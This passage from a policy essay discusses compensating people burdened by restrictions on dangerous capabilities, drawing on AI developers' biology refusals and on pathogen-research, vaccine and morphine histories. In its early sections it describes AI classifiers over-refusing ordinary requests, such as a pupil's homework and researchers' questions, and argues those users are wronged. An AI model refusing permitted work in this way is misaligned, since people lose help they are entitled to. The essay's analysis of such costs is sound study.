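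A developer's refusal would be closer to a government ban if every capable model refused the same requests and governments suppressed the open-weight alternatives. At present, a biologist who is refused ordinary help can often get it from another seller. But if only the one or two strongest models have the ability she needs, there may be no other seller, and a refusal then affects her much as a ban would.

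When a government orders a restriction, as the US government did in June, the restriction is plainly a ban. Some cases fall between a government order and a company's own decision. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Anthropic built its verification programme for life scientists with the government. If a company agrees to a request because it fears an order, the government shouldn't be able to avoid paying compensation by making a request instead.

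### Blocked by mistake or by design

A classifier might block a pupil's homework question by mistake, or block a vaccine researcher's question because it was designed to. A. M. Viens, Cécile Bensimon and Ross Upshur (2009), quoted in *Reciprocity and Ethical Tuberculosis Treatment and Control*, make a distinction that is useful here. They say society should compensate people who carry a disproportionate burden by complying with a restriction, and should "make restitution to those individuals wronged" by unfair or intolerable treatment.

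The first duty applies to the vaccine researcher. The answer to her question could also help an attacker, so refusing it makes other people safer, and she goes without it for their benefit. Blocking the pupil's question protects nobody, and the only argument for it is that a classifier with no false alarms would let too many dangerous questions through.

A developer can have a good enough reason for a limit that mistakenly refuses some users, so the mistake doesn't automatically wrong them. A medical test can likewise give a false positive even when the laboratory does everything properly. But users have a stronger complaint if the developer could easily have avoided the mistake. Anthropic restored about 28 of Claude Opus 5.5's missing BioTIER answers in a week with almost no measured loss of safety, so it could apparently have provided them all along. The people it refused in the meantime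 therefore have a fair claim to restitution, though that might only mean a refund and a corrected classifier, because most of them lost little.

People whom a classifier blocks by mistake often have a stronger claim to compensation than those it blocks by design, even though those blocked by design usually lose more. If the developer corrected every mistake, it or the public would still owe something to the professionals whose access it restricts on purpose.

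Mistakes also make people less willing to accept a restriction. Keene, Dickinson and colleagues reviewed 105 sources for *Decision to self-isolate during the COVID-19 pandemic in the UK* (2024) and found that distrust of test results undermined isolation. Healthcare workers and care home staff in particular resented the prospect of staying home because of a false positive.

Nozick considers a protective agency that delays someone who wants to punish one of its clients, because it doesn't know whether his method of establishing guilt is reliable. If the method proves reliable, Nozick thinks the agency owes him full compensation for the delay. If not, it owes him only enough to remove any disadvantage. Applied to AI, this rule favours honest professionals who have to wait while a developer checks them. If a two-person testing firm loses $1,000 of work a week for four weeks and then passes the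 check, the developer would owe it $4,000. If Anthropic had to pay when it missed its own target time for a decision, it would have a reason to hire more reviewers.

Compensating users for false alarms is difficult in practice because a developer can't recognise every false alarm, and an attacker can also claim that his question was innocent. Anthropic's worry that not charging for refusals would invite probing is a good argument against instant, unlimited refunds. It is a weaker argument against refunds that a person approves after reviewing the request, or against a small monthly allowance for verified accounts.

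### Putting a figure on the loss

Losses from limited AI access can be harder to measure than losses from quarantine, because a quarantined worker can document her lost wages with a payslip, while a biologist can't document a discovery she didn't make. Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* offers a partial answer. It argues that people barred from driving because of epilepsy should be compensated for the extra cost of a substitute, such as taxis. This approach works for a city hospital that can hire a consultant in place of the AI, but not for a rural clinic that can't afford one. If the advice would help the clinic save lives, someone should send it an expert.

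Harris and Holm note that many losses would be smaller than the cost of compensating them. If a classifier wrongly flags 50,000 questions and each user loses ten minutes, valued at $60 an hour, the total loss is $500,000. If assessing each claim took $30 of staff time, handling them all would cost $1.5 million. Automatic credits would be better for these small losses, even if some people got slightly too much.

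Handfield describes a similar trade-off in no-fault motor insurance. Injured drivers usually get less than they would by winning in court, but they don't have to prove fault and are nearly certain to get something. A flat rate for each type of blocked request would have the same advantages, but it would badly underpay the few people who lose a year's research, so they would need a way to make an individual case.

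### What form, and who would owe it

Nozick allows compensation in kind when it costs less than money. His protective agency compensates the people it has disarmed by defending them against its own clients, and it may charge them up to what they would have spent on defending themselves. Claude Security does something similar when it sends a hospital repairs without letting it query Mythos. A developer might compensate biologists in kind by having its own staff run a restricted design task and return only the harmless part of the result.

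Compensation could also take the form of insurance, since a two-person charity may not be able to afford the liabilities that OpenAI attaches to trusted access for biology. Nozick considers a rule that forbids people without liability insurance from taking risky actions, and finds that his principle would require helping those whom the rule disadvantages. They could use that help to buy insurance, and the rule would no longer exclude them. He admits that he is surprised to reach this result from libertarian premises.

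Nozick holds that the people who make a ban and benefit from it should pay, and the Armstrong reasoning suggests that taxpayers should pay when a government gives the order. A developer that restricts people on its own initiative should at least pay for its avoidable mistakes, since it chose the classifier and can improve it. Losses that it imposes by design are harder to assign. The developer would bear them under the contributor principle, and the public it protects would bear them under the beneficiary principle. Holm's *A general approach to compensation for losses incurred* (2020) considers whether a state can escape its duty to compensate because money is short or because the person is responsible for her own situation. The second excuse fails for an honest biologist, because she did nothing to make her questions dangerous.

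Foreigners have the hardest time getting compensation. During the pandemic, some rich countries closed their borders to poorer ones with more cases, and *Public health ethics* suggests that reciprocity might require more support for the people such policies burden. By that reasoning, the United States would owe something to the foreign hospitals and laboratories that waited longer than American ones for Mythos. But American taxpayers would have to fund any compensation, and those hospitals and laboratories have no vote in American elections.

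## How has biology shared the costs of limiting dangerous research?

American taxpayers are unlikely to pay a foreign hospital for waiting longer for an AI model, but biology has one case in which a poorer country won a kind of compensation from the rest of the world. In 2007 Indonesia withheld samples of a deadly flu virus because it couldn't afford a vaccine that a company had made from an Indonesian sample, and the World Health Organization (WHO) eventually wrote new rules in response. Most of the other well-documented limits come from the United States, where officials have tried removing details from papers, cutting off research money and licensing laboratories, and each approach burdened different people.

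### Two papers on bird flu

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use in place of people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had done something similar, and the US government had funded both projects. People seldom caught H5N1, but *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites 340 deaths among 577 confirmed cases by January 2012.

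Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises it on legitimate research with harmful uses, to review both papers. In December 2011, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments, though it had no legal power to require this.

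The board's chair said that people with a legitimate need to know should still get the details, and that the United States did not mean to dominate a global issue, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Authorised researchers would have received the full papers while everyone else read shortened ones, much as AI developers now give vetted users abilities that they withhold from the public. Health officials in countries where H5N1 was killing poultry had among the strongest claims to the details, because they could have checked local viruses for the dangerous mutations.

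The plan lasted about three months. In February 2012, after a meeting at WHO's headquarters, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The board then reviewed revised versions of the papers and voted unanimously to publish one in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Its members had come to think the work less dangerous than it first seemed. But one of them, the geneticist Ken Berns, gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. He said there "wasn't a good international mechanism for forwarding the details" to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to do the job.

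Understandably, nobody volunteered. An agency would have had to decide which scientists in Cairo, Hanoi and Jakarta to trust, and take the blame if one of them leaked the details. It would have gained nothing in return. An AI developer has more reason to run such a list, because it earns money from the people it admits and can close an account that someone misuses, whereas an agency can't take back what a scientist has learned from a paper. Berns's other problem remains, though, because there is still no international body that vets foreign users of AI, and each company does it for itself.

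The dispute also involved export law. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*, and it granted the licence. So 14 years before the US government cut foreigners off from Claude Fable 5, governments were already arguing over whether sharing knowledge counts as exporting it.

### The funding pause of 2014–17

Flu researchers stopped some of this work themselves. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year. In 2013 the US health department set seven conditions for funding similar H5N1 experiments. These included that the virus could arise in nature and that there was no safer way to answer the question. Researchers also had to expect to share what they learned broadly to benefit global health, which meant offering the public something in return for bearing the risk.

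In 2014, government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1, and found smallpox vials that should have been destroyed decades earlier. None of these incidents involved making viruses more dangerous, but in October the White House stopped funding work that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or better at spreading through the air. (MERS, like SARS, is a severe disease caused by a coronavirus.) Agency heads could exempt a project only if it was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

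The pause initially stopped 21 projects supported by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. NIH later let 10 of them continue. The other 11 remained paused until December 2017, while the government held two symposia, paid a contractor to analyze risks and benefits, and wrote new rules. A three-year delay is long for a doctoral student, and there seems to be no record of special compensation for anyone on the stopped projects.

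The pause is still easier to defend than most limits on AI. Even a careful, honest virologist can start an epidemic if a modified virus escapes. Her own work creates the danger, so under the contributor principle she should bear some of the cost of controlling it. An honest biologist's question to a chatbot carries no such risk and only resembles a question that someone else might ask with bad intentions.

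### The order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, an order to end federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research. Gain of function means any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, which includes a great deal of ordinary laboratory work. In *NOT-OD-25-127* (2025), NIH said it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function projects in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries with too little oversight, and would suspend such projects elsewhere.

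By July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. At least 22 were for tuberculosis research, according to a count by Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for such research. Most of these studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium survive antibiotics or evade the immune system. A standard way to test whether a gene makes a bacterium resistant is to alter the gene and see whether the drug still works. The order's definition includes giving a pathogen resistance to a treatment, and NIH flagged 12 of the awards for that reason.

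NIH's experts had judged nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe, but its deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overruled them. NIH defended him in a post on X, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, saying it had asked staff for every project that could possibly fall under the definition and that they had wrongly shortened the list by deciding for themselves which ones did. A temporary pause on everything doubtful is a reasonable first step, and Anthropic did much the same when it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked, but such a pause makes sense only if someone sorts the doubtful cases quickly.

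Tuberculosis kills about 1.3 million people a year, mostly in poor countries. If the 22 awards together had a 1% chance of leading to a treatment that cut deaths by a tenth, delaying that treatment by a year would lead to 1,300 more deaths on average. The suspension would have to prevent at least that much harm to be worthwhile. Treatment Action Group sees no substantial danger to the American public in the studies, though it is a campaign group and not a neutral source. American officials made the decision, but most of the people who would die from a delay live in other countries.

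The White House missed its 2025 deadline for a permanent policy (Reason, 2025) and published the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) in July 2026. The policy bans federal money for work that is likely to make a pathogen more harmful in one of seven ways and could seriously harm society. Unclear cases go to an independent panel, which should answer within 90 days. The policy also bans federal money for any life science research in a country of concern, however harmless, and requires research in other foreign countries to meet American oversight standards.

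The suspensions stay in force until funding agencies issue their own guidance and the panel is running. That guidance was due in mid-November 2026, but no agency seems to have published any by early December. Projects that NIH suspended in July 2025 could therefore have been waiting almost 17 months.

Scientists disagree about whether the policy is too strict. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks officials could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert, believes its drafters meant to chill infectious disease research in general. Both comments appear in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would hamper the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's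 *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The penalties are likely to make universities more cautious than the policy requires. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life science funding for up to five years, but it loses very little by stopping a harmless experiment. An AI developer is in a similar position, because it would take the blame if its model helped start an epidemic, while its refusals mostly burden other people.

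The policy doesn't stop scientists who receive no federal money, although the government is considering ways to reach them. It also allows research done purely on a computer, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. An American virologist could therefore win a federal grant for a design project that her AI model won't help with.

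### What licensing did to research budgets

Older rules on who may handle pathogens give better evidence of what restrictions cost. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and links to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, used forged letterhead to order plague bacteria. No law prohibited him from having them, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*). Congress responded with a law that led to a list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that pose the most severe threats. From 1997 laboratories had to register before they shipped or received one.

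Congress extended the rules in 2001 and 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores in letters that killed five people. Laboratories now have to register even to possess a listed agent, and the government may inspect them. Everyone who handles one has to pass a government security check. By the end of 2012 there were more than 400 registered facilities and 13,000 approved people. The law bars some people outright, including anyone convicted of a serious crime. It also bars nationals of countries that the State Department lists as supporters of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents. The AI order of June 2026 used nationality far more broadly, covering citizens of every foreign country.

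Dias and colleagues, a team led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University, studied the effects in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010. They compared the number of research papers on anthrax and Ebola, both select agents, with US research funding before and after 2002. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that isn't on the select agent list. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) gives the number of papers per million dollars, which can be converted to a cost per paper.

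| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues concluded that select-agent research had become roughly two to five times as expensive. But the cost per paper also rose by half for the unlisted bacterium, which the select-agent rules can't explain. After adjusting for that rise, the cost per paper rose to about 3.7 times its earlier level for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

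Even these figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. The team couldn't match individual grants to papers. Federal spending on defence against bioterrorism rose sharply after the anthrax letters, but new laboratories take years to build and longer to produce results. Some of the money went into vaccines and equipment, which may never lead to a paper. A single control organism is also a weak basis for estimating what would have happened without the rules.

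More people published on anthrax and Ebola each year after the rules took effect than before, although many had feared the rules would drive scientists away. The work also didn't concentrate in a few privileged institutions. But these researchers left the field faster than those who worked on *Klebsiella*, and American teams dropped some of their foreign partners. In anthrax research, collaboration with foreign co-authors declined in studies that did not use live, virulent bacteria. The new controls were least relevant to these studies, so some scientists may have become more cautious than the law required.

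American taxpayers paid most of the cost. The government made the research more expensive but also funded much more of it, so the field grew. This is close to the beneficiary principle, since the public that wanted protection from bioterrorism paid for it through taxes. The extra funding also explains why fewer scientists complained about a fivefold rise in costs than one might expect. The foreign partners received none of the American money. Biologists who lost access to Fable 5 got no comparable increase in their budgets.

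### A promise to share

The Biological Weapons Convention, the main treaty on germ weapons, came into force in 1975 and bans their development and possession. Article X is meant to protect countries that comply. In it, members undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes, and agree to avoid hampering one another's economic development when they apply the treaty. Poorer countries gave up a weapon that few of them could have built, and in return they were supposed to get help with medicine and farming.

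Article III can conflict with the promise in Article X, because it forbids members to help anybody make biological weapons. Since the 1980s the Australia Group, an informal club of mostly rich exporting states, has coordinated export licences for goods that could be used for either peaceful work or weapons. Its lists include pathogens and ordinary vaccine-making equipment, such as fermenters. Iran, Cuba and other members of the Non-Aligned Movement have long complained that this breaks the promise in Article X, because a club they have no say in can refuse a fermenter to a treaty member in good standing. Members of the Australia Group reply that Article III requires them to be careful, and that requiring a licence is not the same as refusing one.

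Both sides have a point, and the treaty can't settle the dispute because it has no inspectors. An Iranian vaccine maker has no recognised way to prove that its fermenters make only vaccine, so exporters judge it by its nationality. India criticised export controls for years, then joined the Australia Group in 2018. Joining was sensible for India, but it did not help the countries still outside the group.

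### Indonesia's viruses

For about fifty years, countries had sent flu samples to laboratories working with WHO, which tracked new strains and passed suitable ones to vaccine makers. Indonesia, which H5N1 had hit hard, stopped sending samples near the end of 2006 and withheld them for most of 2007. An Australian company had made a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, but it was too expensive for Indonesia to use, according to the virologist Malik Peiris in *One world, one health*. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* reports that WHO then admitted that people had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without asking the countries that supplied them.

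Indonesia was now withholding its viruses, and other countries bore the risk that their scientists would learn late if the virus began to spread between people. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* called the refusal "distressing and potentially dangerous", but it also asked why other developing countries supported Indonesia. They could see that a poor country took part in the system at its own expense and then couldn't afford the resulting vaccines.

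WHO's member states responded in 2011 by adopting the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. *Navigating the policy landscape* describes how it works. Laboratories in WHO's flu network exchange samples under one standard agreement. Any outside body that wants a sample, such as a vaccine company, must sign a binding contract with WHO to give something in return. A vaccine maker can, for example, promise to donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it is produced, or to reserve that much at an affordable price. If manufacturers that had each chosen one of these options made a billion doses in the first months of a pandemic, WHO would get at least 100 million to distribute. Companies that use the network also pay towards its running costs every year.

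Nobody knows how well these contracts would work, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. A government with a frightened population might seize the doses before they left the country. The framework also covers only flu, so it did not apply to COVID-19. Still, in *One world, one health*, Peter Horby, a specialist in infectious disease, credits Indonesia's objection with forcing people to think about sharing benefits fairly.

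Withholding samples works only if others can't get them elsewhere. In 2016 Brazil's law on sharing biological material delayed foreign access to Zika virus from the outbreak there. The dispute stopped mattering once Zika reached Puerto Rico, where American researchers could collect it themselves, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*.

Governments are now trying to extend the bargain to other diseases. They adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them. They missed the first deadline for the annex, and in May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave negotiators another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival plans from the African states and the European Union. Both involve binding contracts and a WHO-coordinated laboratory network,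 but they differ on who should hold the samples and genetic data and when a company starts to owe something for using them. Countries also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms that WHO would fill in with each company.

The September round ended without consensus, though *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) described delegates as calm and in no hurry. After another round in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target, twenty years after the Assembly first passed a resolution on flu samples and vaccines.

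### Who may impose a risk on whom?

The board that reviewed the bird-flu papers argued on utilitarian grounds that full publication would do more harm than good, but its members couldn't measure either well. Some virologists thought H5N1's reported death rate, 59% of confirmed cases, was much too high because doctors had counted only people sick enough to reach a hospital. If there had been nine uncounted survivors for every confirmed case, the true rate would have been about 6%, still worse than the flu of 1918. The dispute mattered less to the decision than it seemed to, because either rate would be catastrophic in a virus that spread easily.

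Nicholas Evans, a philosopher who studies dual-use research, thinks the scientists asked too little of themselves. In 2015 he, Lipsitch and Meira Levinson argued that experiments creating potential pandemic viruses should meet the standards for experiments on people, since an accident could infect people who never agreed to take part. They drew on the Nuremberg Code, written after the trials of Nazi doctors, which says an experiment should yield results that can't be obtained by other means, so a scientist would have to show that no safer study would do. Fouchier, Kawaoka and their allies replied that nobody can predict what a study will teach, so calculations of its risks and benefits are unreliable. That is true, but the uncertainty is as much a reason for caution as for going ahead.

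The philosopher Michael Selgelid, whom NIH asked for an ethical analysis during the funding pause, argues that a risky study becomes more acceptable as its expected benefits grow, its risks shrink, and people share both more fairly. A study that endangered everyone to make a vaccine that only rich countries could buy would rate poorly by this standard, even if the science were good. Indonesia made much the same complaint about the flu system.

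Selgelid's test gives a more mixed result for limits on AI. Everyone benefits from protection against an engineered pandemic, but specialists bear most of the burden. A limit that most people would gladly accept could still be unfair, and a developer could make it fairer by narrowing it or by helping the people whose work it blocks.

Selgelid has also worried about who decides, because scientists and journal editors don't see secret intelligence and may underestimate a threat, while officials who do see it tend to censor too much. In 2007 he and the Australian philosopher Seumas Miller compared ways of governing dual-use research, from leaving it to each scientist to putting the state in full control, and found fault with both extremes. Miller has since argued that scientists, their institutions and governments are jointly responsible for preventing misuse. If he is right, governments can't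 leave the whole job to AI companies and then blame them for every mistake, and companies have duties beyond obeying the law.

### Vials and questions

Licensing works for pathogens partly because they are physical. Inspectors can check the freezers in 400 laboratories, but they can't visit everyone who types a question about viruses. A developer, however, can see every request that reaches its own servers, while a pathogen inspector can't see everything done in a laboratory. It therefore makes more sense for a government to license and inspect the few companies that run frontier models than the people who use them. This kind of control doesn't work for open-weight models, just as it didn't work for the bird-flu papers once journals had published them.

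Unlike AI access programmes, the security check for pathogens has one government in charge, published rules and a right of appeal for scientists who fail. An AI company writes its own criteria and can change them, and a researcher whom Anthropic has approved may have to start again with OpenAI. The pathogen check is also much easier to run because it covers 13,000 people, while hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals may need advanced security tools.

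Indonesia's tactic would be hard to copy because vaccine makers needed its viruses, while few AI developers need anything that only Indonesia has. The nearest equivalent may be evidence of new attacks. If a country's banks are the first to be hit by a new kind of AI-driven break-in, the country could offer developers information they want in return for access to defensive tools. But that information goes out of date quickly, and the same criminals will probably soon attack a country that sets fewer conditions on sharing evidence, just as Zika spread to countries with fewer conditions.

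Someone who learns how to design a virus still has to make it, which usually means ordering DNA from a company that could check the sequence. The better those checks are, the less protection an AI model's refusal adds, and the more freely a developer could answer biologists. DNA sellers and their customers would then carry more of the cost, probably through slightly more expensive or slower orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the US screening policy currently covers only federally funded science, and argues that Congress could close the gap with a text that already exists. Until it does, AI developers have a reason to keep refusing questions that better screening might make safe to answer.

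## What has restricting medicines done to patients in poor countries?

Indonesia could bargain over flu vaccines because drug companies needed its viruses. Patients in poor countries have usually had nothing to bargain with when other people's caution kept a medicine from them. The cases of morphine, the first rotavirus vaccine and antibiotics show how much harm this can do, and how hard it is to separate that harm from the effects of poverty. People who are ill now may be harmed in a similar way when an AI developer delays a model that might speed up medical research.

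### Morphine

Morphine is a dual-use drug. It treats severe pain cheaply and effectively, but it is also addictive and criminals sell it. The main treaty on such drugs, the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, therefore requires governments to confine narcotics to medicine and science and to make sure that patients can get them. *The Status and Prescription Patterns of Opioid Utilization* describes the second duty as a promise not to "unduly restrict" supply.

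Each year, a government sends the International Narcotics Control Board, which supervises the treaty, an estimate of how much morphine its patients will need, and later reports how much they used. Exporters aren't supposed to ship more than the estimate covers. A government can raise its estimate during the year, so the treaty doesn't hold medical use down by itself. But if hospitals had almost no morphine last year and the health ministry bases its estimate on what they used, it will ask for almost none again. Clark, Crowther and colleagues (2022), in *Calculating worldwide needs for morphine for pain in advanced cancer*, point out that the Board publishes how much countries request and consume, but not how much their patients need.

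In 2017 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* calculated that the world distributed about 299 tonnes of opioids a year, measured as morphine, of which low-income countries received about 0.1 tonne. The newest WHO figures, reported by Medical Brief, cover only morphine. In 2021, high-income countries used 125.9 daily doses per million people and low-income countries used 2. Some rich countries prescribe too much, but overprescribing can't plausibly explain a 63-fold gap.

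Poverty explains part of it. Human Rights Watch (2017) reports the commission's estimate that a basic package of palliative care, including personal care as well as medicines, would cost low-income countries about $2.40 per person a year, which is about a quarter of the health budget of a government that spends $10 per person. But upper-middle-income countries, including China and Russia, accounted for 52% of the unmet need for morphine, and could have met it with much less than 0.01% of their health spending. MLO's *People with medical needs are “left behind in pain” reveals new report* (2023) reports that WHO also found that morphine consumption varies widely among equally wealthy countries and doesn't match medical need.

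Making morphine locally doesn't ensure that patients can get it. A Nepalese company began making morphine tablets in 2011, but four years later Nepal used only 0.27 mg of opioids per person, measured as morphine, according to *Palliative care services for cancer patients in Nepal, a lower-middle-income country*. The average was 1.7 mg in South-East Asia and 61.5 mg worldwide. Uganda also makes its own oral morphine, yet *Perceptions of Barriers to Using Opioid Analgesics* cites an estimate that only 2.3% of Ugandans who need it can get it.

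The same article lists obstacles that researchers found in several African countries, including strict laws, small import budgets, health workers who know little about opioids, prescribers who fear making a mistake, and rules that let only doctors prescribe. Human Rights Watch (2015) puts much of the blame on harsh laws that countries passed at the height of the "war on drugs". The organization campaigns on the issue, but the gaps between equally rich countries support its explanation.

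Nobody can say precisely how much of the shortage each cause accounts for, because the causes make each other worse. Suppose two districts of 100,000 people both let only doctors prescribe morphine. One has 300 doctors, or one for every 333 people, and the other has 5, or one for every 20,000. The rule barely affects the first district but nearly ends pain relief in the second. Either training more doctors or letting nurses prescribe would help the second district.

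The caution has some basis, since loose prescribing in the United States helped cause an epidemic of addiction, and a country with no means of tracking prescriptions could repeat some of that. *Towards opioid access without excess* argues that overuse in some rich countries can't justify denying appropriate treatment elsewhere. That seems right, since denying morphine to a cancer patient in Nepal protects hardly anyone in the United States.

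No treaty governs limits on AI, so no government has promised to keep withheld capabilities available for legitimate use. But the history of opioid controls suggests that such a promise would do little for patients unless it were enforced.

### The vaccine that America gave up

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In 1998 the United States licensed the first vaccine against it, RotaShield, which had prevented 70–90% of severe cases in trials. Within a year, a national reporting system had received 15 reports of vaccinated babies with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Officials then suspended vaccination, as *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* describes. About 650,000 American children had received the vaccine by then. A few dozen needed surgery and one died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Decades, Developing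 World Is Still Waiting for a Vital Vaccine*. The manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew RotaShield in 1999.

The usual estimate is one extra case of intussusception for every 10,000 babies vaccinated against rotavirus, and *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* cites a range of 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 12,000. Rotavirus killed 20 to 60 American children a year and about 500,000 in Africa and Asia, according to *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* (Bhan and Green, 2011).

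The table compares the effects of vaccinating a million babies in each setting. It assumes 4 million births a year in the United States and 100 million in Africa and Asia. It also assumes the vaccine prevents 80% of rotavirus deaths in the United States but only 50% in poor countries, where later rotavirus vaccines have worked less well. The American death rate from intussusception is based on the one death among 650,000 children. In developing countries, up to a quarter of children with intussusception die, according to *Acute intestinal intussusception among children under five years of age*.

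| Per million babies vaccinated | United States | Africa and Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths without a vaccine | 5 to 15 | about 5,000 |
| Deaths the vaccine would prevent | 4 to 12 | about 2,500 |
| Extra cases of intussusception | about 100 | about 100 |
| Deaths from those cases | 1 or 2 | up to 25 |

The vaccine would therefore have saved about 100 children in Africa and Asia for each one it killed. The complication would have had to be 100 times as common for the vaccine to do more harm than good there. The figure of 500,000 deaths may have been too high, since *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination* gives later estimates of about 450,000 deaths without vaccination in 2008 and 200,000 in 2015. Even if the true figure for 1999 was 200,000, the vaccine would have saved 40 children for each one it killed.

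The American figures are much closer but still slightly favour the vaccine, although a single death is a poor basis for a rate. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk*, which draws on committee transcripts and interviews with six former officials and advisers, finds that a wish to protect public confidence in childhood vaccination also strongly influenced the officials who dropped the vaccine. A country where few children die of diarrhoea can reasonably give up a vaccine against it to keep parents' trust in the measles vaccine.

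### Should one country's caution bind others?

The American decision had no legal force in other countries, and US health officials encouraged them to keep studying RotaShield. But Wyeth stopped making the vaccine, which ended any chance of further trials. In November 2000 the company told the European Commission that it was giving up its European licence, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Withdrawal of the Marketing Authorisation for the Medicinal Product “Rotaschield-Rotavirus vaccine”* (2001). Wyeth had charged $38 a dose in the United States, and it stood to make little profit by producing the vaccine only for countries that couldn't pay close to that price. Many poorer countries also relied on American or European regulators to judge new medicines.

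According to MIT Technology Review, health ministers considered the evidence on RotaShield at a meeting WHO called in February 2000. They had good reasons to hesitate. They would have had to tell parents that their children were getting a vaccine that American children no longer got. A minister whose country couldn't track side effects might not have found out if the risk was higher there. If poor countries routinely accept products that rich ones reject, companies might also put less effort into making those products safe.

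Bhan and Green think the withdrawal was prudent in the United States and "terribly costly" elsewhere. They think people judging a vaccine should ask how well it would work in a particular population and whether a less risky method would do. This answers the charge of a double standard. Parents in Boston and Dhaka can both insist that a vaccine save many more children than it harms, yet reach different decisions because the disease differs. But people in Dhaka have to make their own decision. The charge would be much stronger if an American company or official had decided that a riskier vaccine was good enough for Bangladeshis.

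It is less clear how many children died because of the withdrawal. Bhan and Green say it may have led to millions of deaths. The next two vaccines got American licences in 2006 and 2008, so the gap was at least seven years. If every child in Africa and Asia had received RotaShield, it could have prevented 250,000 deaths a year, or 1.75 million over seven years. If 20% had received it, the total would be 350,000. Even 20% may be optimistic, because by July 2011 only 24 countries had added any rotavirus vaccine to their national programmes, and none of them was a low-income country. By then price was a bigger obstacle than safety. Caution probably caused a very large number of deaths, though many of those children would have died anyway because of poverty.

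The caution also had a benefit, because manufacturers had to test the next vaccines on more than 60,000 babies each, and those vaccines turned out to be safer. They caused intussusception in about one in 51,000 vaccinated babies in Mexico and one in 68,000 in Brazil. *Epidemiology of intussusception among infants in Ethiopia, 2013-2016* reports that a study of seven African countries found no increase in intussusception in the week after either dose.

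The effects of the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 spread similarly, from foreign users to everyone. In both cases, one government weighed the risks to its own citizens, and a company's practical difficulties then made the decision affect many more people.

### Antibiotics

RotaShield's risk fell on the babies who took it, but part of the risk of antibiotics falls on other people. Each course kills the bacteria that are easiest to kill and leaves more room for resistant ones, which makes the drug slightly less useful to later patients. Doctors therefore try to prescribe antibiotics sparingly and save the newest for infections that nothing else will cure.

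The most widely used estimate, published in *The Lancet* in 2024 by an international research project, is that drug resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, meaning those people would have lived if their infections had responded to drugs. A broader count, which includes every death that a resistant infection contributed to, is 4.71 million. The Center for Disease Dynamics, Economics & Policy, a research organisation, estimated in 2019 that 5.7 million people a year die of infections that antibiotics could treat, most of them in low- and middle-income countries. That is about five times the number of deaths directly caused by resistance, but only about 1.2 times the broader count. More drugs alone wouldn't save all of the 5.7 million, because some reach a doctor too late or get the wrong diagnosis.

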